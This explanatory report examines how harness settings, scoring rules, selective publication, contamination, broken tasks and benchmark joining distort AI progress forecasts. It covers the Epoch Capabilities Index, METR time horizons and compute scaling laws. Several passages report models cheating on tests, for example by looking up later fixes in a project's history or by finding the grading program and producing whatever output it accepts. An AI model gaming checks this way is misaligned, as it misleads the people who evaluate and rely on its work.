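Limits on a run can also lower a score. OpenAI tested models on 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the first score but only 3.4 times the second. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI gave a different explanation, that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell for Sol.

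### The scoring rule

The same run can also produce two very different scores. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and a company website. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The graders check the final result against an average of 27 checkpoints per task and calculate two scores:

full completion = tasks with full credit / all tasks

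partial score = average share of credit per task

An agent that earned 90% of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 90% and a full-completion score of zero. The difference is also large for real models.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 14.8% | 48.7% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | 1.5 |
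| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 1.6 |

In log-odds, the two scores differ by a similar amount for every model, so they give similar slopes. The gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is about 0.57 log-odds units on either score. Some of that gain may come from changes to the benchmark, because Opus 4.8 was tested on the June version and Opus 5 on the August one.

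Even with the same slope, the choice of score greatly affects a forecast date. Starting from Opus 5, the partial score would reach 90% after about two and a half more gains of that size, while full completion would need more than five.

OpenAI's launch tables give only the partial score for Astra, 72.6%. It comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent* (2026). The figures for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic, which OpenAI notes used modified tasks and grading in that model's system card, so even two partial scores may not be comparable.

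### Which results a company publishes

A company can test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, where some companies could test variants privately before a release. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and random errors in their ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

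Meta admitted that it had promoted scores for a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it gave developers, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting the scores, but that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them.

Inflated ratings can affect forecasts of other benchmarks too. Pimpale and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings as the common scale for their agent forecast. An inflated rating for a recent model would steepen their trend line of ratings over release dates, which would also steepen their forecast for SWE-bench Verified.

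The choice of benchmark also matters. OpenAI's launch post for Astra opens with the model's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and two other tests. Further down, it reports that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That is barely above Sol's 60.9 and below Fable 5.1's 65.7. A forecaster who collected only the headline results would infer a large improvement, although the index shows almost none over Sol.

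Companies also publish scores for competitors' models. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The current table shows 87.8% again. This tier has 43 problems, so a ten-point difference is about four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run.

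### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. The original fixes are public, so models may have seen them in training. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini recalled both from little more than a task's ID.

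Contamination could account for an entire recent trend in scores on this benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, for instance because the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify. Those tasks added 6.2 points to its score, and the best published score had risen by only 6.0 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 legitimately, but the trend could be unreliable even if contamination doesn't explain all of them.

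An agent can also find the answer during the test, for example by looking up a later fix in the project's history. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after finding that some models had done this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

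This bias seems to be growing. Cursor, which makes coding software, reran SWE-bench Pro in a harness that blocked such shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, but the newer Opus 4.8 and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 each lost well over ten. The stricter harness may also have hindered some legitimate work, and no independent group ran the comparison. If the pattern is right, part of the recent rise in SWE-bench Pro scores comes from newer models finding answers through shortcuts more often. METR has similar difficulty scoring runs in which models cheat.

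### Faulty tasks

Some of the tasks that models fail are impossible to solve fairly. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of those problems were flawed. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features the description left out.

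That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If models could solve all the others, scores would level off at 83.6%, only slightly above the 80.9% record at the time. A forecaster who assumed a 100% ceiling would overestimate how much scores could still rise.

The real ceiling on SWE-bench Verified scores is uncertain. Epoch AI had earlier cited error rates of 5–10% for the benchmark, and in its own runs at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. Contamination may explain part of the difference, since a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that a correct solution written without that knowledge would fail.

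OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and a panel of engineers flagged 34.1%. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

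Those figures imply that broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. A model that failed every broken task could have scored at most about 70%, so one that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. Weak tests accepted an incomplete fix on some of these tasks, and on others the model may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered it or found it in the project's history.

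FrontierMath needed a similar correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). A month later, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Epoch wrote in its newsletter that the new results showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

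Wrong answer keys flatten a trend in percentage points. If a share e of the keys is wrong and models never match them by chance, then:

measured score = (1 − e) × true score

If a third of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that truly solves 60% of the problems scores 40%, and one that solves 90% scores 60%, so a real gain of 30 points looks like 20. Correcting the keys then raises the scores of models that haven't changed. A forecaster who puts old and corrected scores in the same series would count that increase as progress.

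### When outside runs agree

Outside testers often reproduce company scores when they use the same conditions. ARC Prize ran Astra in the Provider Adapter harness and got 99.9%, the same score as in OpenAI's table. The dispute was over which harness to use, not whether OpenAI's score was accurate.

The OSWorld 2.0 results are also fairly close. OpenAI reports a partial score of 65.7% for Sol on the offline subset. The benchmark's official result on the full set, averaged over two runs, is 62.7%. The subset leaves out 26 tasks, which alone could explain the 3-point difference.

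Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through typed commands, is weaker evidence. Astra's score in OpenAI's launch post changed from 57.7% to 57.9%, which suggests that whatever OpenAI corrected made little difference, but both numbers came from OpenAI.

These cases are too few to establish a typical gap between company and independent scores. The Center for AI Safety tests every model in the same setup for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which removes one source of differences between companies. But more results from the same tester don't necessarily add independent evidence. In Costa's audit of 71 quantitative results used to track AI progress, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work, and any flaw in its tasks or methods could affect all 52.

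### When a bias changes the slope

Suppose the true log-odds of success start at a and rise by b each year. Testing conditions add a bias that starts at c and grows by d each year. After t years, the measured log-odds are:

measured log-odds = (a + c) + (b + d)t

If the bias is constant, d is zero and the slope is correct. The forecast date for a given score can still be wrong, because the whole line is too high or too low. If c is positive, the date is too early by c/b years. If the bias grows, the slope is also wrong.

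In an invented example, a company's best score on a benchmark rises from 40% to 70% in a year, but the company also added a search tool and a code interpreter to its test harness. The new model would have scored 62% in the old harness, so the tools account for 8 of the 30 points.

Only 0.90 of the reported 1.25-unit rise in log-odds comes from the model. The right forecast therefore depends on whether and how the tools change next.

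| Assumption | Rise in log-odds per year | Score after another year | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools keep improving at the same pace | 1.25 | 89% | 1.1 years |
| Tools stay as they are now | 0.90 | 85% | 1.5 years |
| All tests use the old harness | 0.90 | 80% | 1.9 years |

If the tools had been available from the start and had raised both scores by the same amount in log-odds, the slope would have been 0.90 throughout. Even then, the score would reach 90% about five months earlier than in the old harness.

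A bias that is constant on one scale can grow on another. For example, a bias that adds eight percentage points to every score grows in log-odds as scores approach 100%. The gap between OSWorld 2.0's two scoring rules is nearly constant in log-odds but ranges from 34 to 37 percentage points. A forecaster therefore has to check whether a bias is constant on the scale used for the fit.

### Why no harness is neutral

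Companies object that a simple harness can make a good model look weak. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders investigated Sol's low scores and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

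Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its earlier reasoning was retained and long conversations were summarised, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products retain it, which is a good argument for using the higher score to judge what the product can do.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with human-level general ability should be able to solve the games through that interface. But identical conditions can favour some models over others. A model that writes its plans in visible notes loses less in the Standard harness than one that keeps them in private reasoning. This may be why Astra did better there with reasoning switched off than at low reasoning effort.

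A fixed harness can also make progress look slower than it is. If companies increasingly train their models to rely on memory and tools that the harness lacks, its scores will understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

Using the best available harness has the opposite problem, because the score also measures the work that engineers have put into the software around the model, and they may put more work into the newest models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, then cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built. A forecaster who recorded those two results as successive points would see rapid progress even though the model hadn't changed.

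Running old and new models in both harnesses would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the harness. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both, but its comparison of Sol and Astra lacks one of the four scores needed, Sol's on the unpublished games in the Provider Adapter harness. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol on the public games. If Sol would score about the same on the unpublished games, the gain from Sol to Astra would be about 62 points with the company's settings and 55 with the standard ones.

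## Joining successive benchmarks into one series

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a long trend, even when every score comes from the same harness. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2% two years later. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. MMLU is therefore saturated (scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models), and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

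On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that MMLU's lead author helped write, the top score was 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. A forecaster can't continue the MMLU series with these scores, because 44.7% on the newer test is a greater achievement than 86.4% on MMLU.

To join two successive benchmarks, a forecaster needs to know how much harder the newer one is. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR's time horizon instead measures difficulty by how long each task takes people.

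### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI applies a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve from the first section, turns these three numbers into a predicted score:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from failing almost everything to solving almost everything within a narrow range of capability. In log-odds, the equation is a straight line:

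logit(score) = α_b(C_m − D_b)

Release dates and training compute don't appear in the equation, so the method doesn't assume that capability rises with either.

The researchers collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup, and others from outside sources, where the harness could differ from model to model. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such a model links few benchmarks to one another. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

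In an invented example, two models have scores on both an old test, A, and a newer, harder test, B. These overlapping models connect the two tests. A third model has a score only on test B, because test A was saturated by the time that model came out.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 73% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| Newest | not tested | 73% | 3.0 |

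If test A's difficulty is set to 0 and its slope to 1, a model's capability equals its log-odds on A, which is about 1.0 for the oldest model and 2.0 for the middle one. On test B, the same two models have log-odds of about −3 and −1. One unit of capability therefore adds two units of log-odds on B, so B's slope is 2. At that slope, the middle model's log-odds of −1 put it half a unit of capability below a 50% score, so B's difficulty is 2.5. The newest model has log-odds of about +1 on B, so its capability is half a unit above B's difficulty, at 3.0. The equation also predicts it would score about 95% on test A, which it never took.

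The real calculation has 255 unknowns and more than five times as many scores. No set of values can match all the scores, so the result is a compromise among them.

### Why old scores change

Because all the values depend on each other, new data can change the estimated capability of a model that nobody has retested. Suppose someone runs the oldest model on test B in a better harness, and it scores 10% instead of 5%. B's slope falls to about 1.2 and its difficulty rises to about 2.8. The newest model's estimated capability rises from 3.0 to 3.6, and its lead over the middle model grows from 1.0 to 1.6. A forecaster should therefore take every value in a series from the same edition of the index and expect the trend to shift a little in the next edition.

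Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are the most likely to change. Most models still score near zero on these benchmarks, where the curve is almost flat, so a wide range of difficulties fits about equally well. The researchers think their method overestimates these difficulties. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in the data, so an overestimate of 0.5 units would make the forecast date for a 50% score about 11 months too late.

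### What a unit means

The scores determine only the relative distances between models and benchmarks. Predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if all of them double and every slope is halved. To settle on one set of numbers, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A gain of one unit therefore means a gain of one unit of log-odds on WinoGrande. The published ECI rescales these values linearly into larger numbers that are easier to read, which doesn't change the order of the models or the relative size of the gaps.

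On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has 2.65. The equation predicts that this gap of 1.05 would raise a WinoGrande score only from 83% to 93%, but would raise the score on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 5 from 8% to 94%. The researchers suggest using familiar models as a yardstick. For instance, OpenAI's o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. They concede that people have only vague intuitions about the size of such a jump, and it is hard to picture what a model two jumps beyond GPT-5 could do.

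On this scale the best models have improved in roughly a straight line. That is partly a result of the scale. The same model of the data can be written with new variables, u = e^C for each model's capability and v = e^D for each benchmark's difficulty:

odds of success = (u_m / v_b)^α_b

This version predicts exactly the same scores, but a steady gain of 0.55 units a year in C is a gain of 73% a year in u, which on an ordinary chart curves upward more steeply each year. We can't tell from benchmark scores which of the two is the true measure of capability. Forecasters can, however, test the straight line's prediction that log-odds on any one benchmark rise by the same amount each year.

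Even that depends on the logistic curve. The cut-off straight line from the first section fits the scores about equally well but would space the models differently, especially those with scores near either limit.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, which works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for about 81% of the variation between models on average. But some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Claude Opus 4 has a capability of 2.26, slightly below o3-mini's 2.29, and would probably rank higher if more of the 38 benchmarks tested coding. The choice of benchmarks can therefore affect the trend when a company that specialises takes the lead. This also matters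 for Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, because it adds internal tests.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's scale is based on how long tasks take people. It had to cover both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no benchmark had tasks both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

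METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Each doubling of the task length lowers the model's log-odds of success by β. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%, and it follows from the same two numbers:

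log₂(80% horizon) = log₂ h − 1.39 / β

In an invented example, a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and β is 0.5. Its chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task, 38% on a 16-hour task and 27% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. These durations are not the model's own working time, which may be much shorter.

The equation has the same form as the one behind the ECI, with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from human working times, so the result is in hours, which people can relate to their own work. METR also fits each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the estimates for older ones, although adding or removing tasks can change them all.

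The two scales largely agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons. It puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes and GPT-5's at about 3 hours, close to METR's own estimates. This is only modest evidence that both scales track the same thing, since any two measures that rise with almost every new model will correlate strongly. Single benchmarks accounted for less of the variation, with a median of 62% across the 18 that had enough data, and SWE-bench Verified did not help predict time horizons.

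A model's time horizon in hours depends on the tasks used to measure it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's time-horizon idea to a different benchmark, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and gets much longer horizons than METR does for the same models.

| Model | METR | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 | about 3 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 37.7 hours |

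The horizon also grew by different amounts from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, about 180-fold on METR's tasks and about 94-fold on WeirdML. The second figure is very uncertain, because WeirdML's 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from 4 to 51 minutes. Still, a horizon of "12 hours" is only meaningful together with the name of the task suite. A forecaster who switched from METR's suite to WeirdML between two models would record a jump caused by the change of suite.

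### From suite 1.0 to suite 1.1

METR replaced both its task suite and its testing software in January 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the new suite, version 1.1, has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, and early models such as GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools. METR also left out models that had been far behind the best when they were released. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but a chart that goes back to GPT-2 has to combine results from the old and new task suites.

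METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks public models, but METR may measure a new one late or not at all. This could affect the trend if the models METR skips differ from the ones it tests.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting's regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted values from becoming extreme. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If horizons double every four months, 20% is only about 1.3 months of progress. But because the mistake had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones, it also made the trend steeper.

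### Near the top of the suite

The newest points are very uncertain. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or almost 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. The 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released just two months earlier, and it contributed to the impression that progress had sped up. Lee argues that nobody can tell whether the speed-up was real or a statistical accident.

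The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, but the longest tasks in the suite take people only about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours with this suite unreliable.

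When an ordinary benchmark saturates, progress appears to stop, as with MMLU, where scores bunch up below 93%. Estimates from a saturated time-horizon suite keep rising, because time horizons have no upper limit, but they become so noisy that they could fit almost any rate of progress. Another suite, which tests models without letting them write out their reasoning, has the same problem. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated it, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could place the model's horizon only between 8 minutes and an hour.

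Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can take several weeks away from their jobs.

Time horizons depend on the choice of tasks as well as their length. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* also estimates horizons without the public tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most models' horizons barely change, but Claude Opus 4.6's falls by 40%. The drop is due to its high scores on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, and those scores appear to be legitimate.

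The human times also contain errors, which flatten METR's curve much as errors in compute flatten a line of scores against compute. A flatter curve crosses 80% at shorter tasks, so the 80% horizon comes out too low. For the most capable models, most of the tasks lie on the part of the curve above 50%, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at longer tasks, and the 50% horizon comes out too high. One correction would lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

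In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This criticism is most serious for a forecast if the error differs between short and long tasks, because an error that scaled all the times equally would leave the growth rate unchanged. The error is hardest to check for long tasks, since so few people attempt them.

### When a model cheats

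METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and didn't consider them robust. The values differed according to how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. An agent can cheat, for example, by finding the program that checks its work and producing whatever output the program accepts.

A tester can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Counting it as a failure gives credit only for honest solutions, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Leaving it out raises the result if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because most of the excluded runs would otherwise have been failures.

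In a hypothetical example, a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds in three without cheating, fails in three without cheating, and cheats in the other four. If β is again 0.5, counting those four attempts as successes rather than failures makes the 50% horizon about ten times longer.

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30% | 5 hours |
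| Leave out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 52 hours |

If newer models cheat more often, the three rules give different growth rates as well as different levels, even when each rule is applied consistently.

### METR's November 2026 update

The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research. METR says it covers the models' strengths, the limits of their judgement, their life-cycle costs and the growth trend.

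METR's update to its time horizon plot adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

Two of the new tests illustrate the difference. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason is that companies have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to a choice such as which research question to pursue, because the result may take months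 to judge.

The longer tasks should make it easier to find where the best models start to fail. But METR estimated how long people would need for them, and errors in those estimates would have the flattening effect described above. If METR added more judgement tasks to the suite, time horizons would probably fall even though the models hadn't changed, so the old and new results would no longer form one series. Keeping the judgement tasks separate avoids this, but no model has produced anything useful on them, so there is no trend to extend. Forecasters are left with coding tasks near the top of the scale and some judgement tasks near the bottom, and neither group measures the rate of progress well.

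### An audit of the links

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from a public record of models, scores and training compute, but found the record too thin for the planned analysis. The resulting audit, which stops at 12 August 2026, covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections.

The first problem was that few systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

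| Data available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |

A forecaster who wants to relate time horizon to compute can use only seven older models from a few companies, because the others lack one of the two figures. Open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have compute figures but no time horizons. Closed systems have time horizons, but most of them, including all the selected 2026 releases, have no compute figure. A line through seven points can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods or a different harness, even if it looks smooth.

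Costa then checked how well results on one test translate into results on its successor by fitting a straight line from the logarithm of the old horizon to the logarithm of the new one, using seven models measured on both of METR's suites. If the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope would be 1. It was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a model whose horizon is twice as long as another's on suite 1.0 would have a horizon about 2.3 times as long on suite 1.1, and a tenfold difference would become a 16-fold one. A single conversion factor can't correct for that, so joining old values to new ones could change the growth rate.

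The evidence for this is weak, since the interval comes close to 1. The slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa left out one model at a time, so the result doesn't depend on any single model. The method ignores errors in the old horizons. Such errors usually make a slope too flat, although errors that both suites share could have a different effect.

For six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope between the two sets of scores was 0.976 in log-odds but 1.312 in raw percentages. In the ECI's terms, a log-odds slope near 1 means that the two tests have about the same slope parameter and differ mainly in difficulty. This supports using log-odds to join them. But MMLU-Pro has different questions, more answer options and greater demands on reasoning, so the result doesn't prove that both tests measure the same ability.

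With so few models in common, either comparison would reliably detect a slope only if it differed from 1 by at least about 25%. If the noise and spread of scores stayed the same, detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 models for the MMLU pair and 31 for METR's suites. METR re-estimated only 14 when it changed suites. Old models become harder to test once companies withdraw them, so testers need to run both versions of a benchmark while the models are still available.

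METR's time-horizon programme produced 73% of the quantitative results in the record. Although 16 sources appear at least once, Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally large sources. No other long-running programme overlaps with METR's enough to reveal an error in METR's tasks or curve fitting.

The audit is a preprint by a single author. Costa selected the systems partly because the planned analysis needed them, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. The percentages could therefore be quite different in a complete catalogue of AI models. The shortage of closed models with compute figures is less likely to depend on the selection, since companies have largely stopped publishing those figures. A further review of 56 sources found 16 other kinds of measurement, including cost, reliability and field experiments, but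 no single better one that could replace the existing scales.

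## Predicting scores from training compute

Outsiders know both the training compute and the ability of very few frontier models, but researchers who train their own models know how much compute each one took. They can train several small models, fit a curve to the results and test the forecast by training a larger one. Most first use training compute to predict a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, and then use the loss to predict its benchmark score.

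### The two functions

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the actual next token. A model that always gave that token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have 0.69. Any rise in p lowers the loss, so loss can improve smoothly while a model still fails every question on a benchmark.

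Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, start from the standard formula for loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers find all five constants by fitting the formula to trained models. If a developer increases N and D in the same proportion, each grows with the square root of compute, because compute is about 6 × N × D. When α and β are equal, as Gadre and colleagues assume, loss then depends on compute alone:

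L = E + λ / C^(α/2)

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but these are observed patterns that could break down beyond that range.

For the second step, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a sigmoid:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

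The score starts at b, roughly the result expected from guessing, and rises towards a + b as the loss falls. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets how steep the curve is.

In an invented example, a model trained with compute C has a loss of L = 0.6 + 0.8 × (C / 10^21)^(−0.2). Its score on a test with four options per question is 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(8(L − 0.9))).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score |
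|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.40 | 26% |
| 10^22 | 1.10 | 37% |
| 10^23 | 0.92 | 60% |
| 10^24 | 0.80 | 77% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, but the largest gain in score comes between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, where the sigmoid is steep. Errors in the loss forecast also affect the predicted score most in this range. If the true loss at 10^23 FLOP is 0.05 lower than forecast, the model scores 67% instead of 60%. The same error at 10^21 FLOP changes the score by less than one percentage point.

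### One team, one recipe

The cleanest tests come from teams that train every model in the same way, so that little varies except size and data. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the loss of two large models from experiments that used 300 times less compute. They needed more compute to predict scores, about a twentieth of what the largest model used, and came within one percentage point of that model's average error rate over 17 tasks. They had picked those tasks because a model with only 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 points above chance on each.

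Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict single tasks. They trained 16 small "ladder" models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and forecast the scores of two much larger ones with 7 and 13 billion. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. Instead of the loss on general text, they used the loss on each benchmark's correct answers. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

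| Task | Predicted | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | −0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | −0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | −1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | +2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | −3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | −10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | −11.1 |

The first four forecasts are accurate to about 2 points. The other four tasks have an average error of 6.9 points across both target models. Scores on the badly predicted tasks also tended to vary more between neighbouring checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), which makes forecasting harder. Bhagia and colleagues had already excluded two other tasks because scores on them did not rise steadily even among the ladder models.

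On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, both steps made the predicted score too low. Even with the 13-billion-parameter model's true loss, the sigmoid would have given a score about 3.5 points too low. The forecast loss was also too high, which brought the total error to 11 points.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters should avoid this compounding by skipping the loss. The team, at Apple, fitted scores directly to compute:

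−ln(score) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that random guessing scores zero. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

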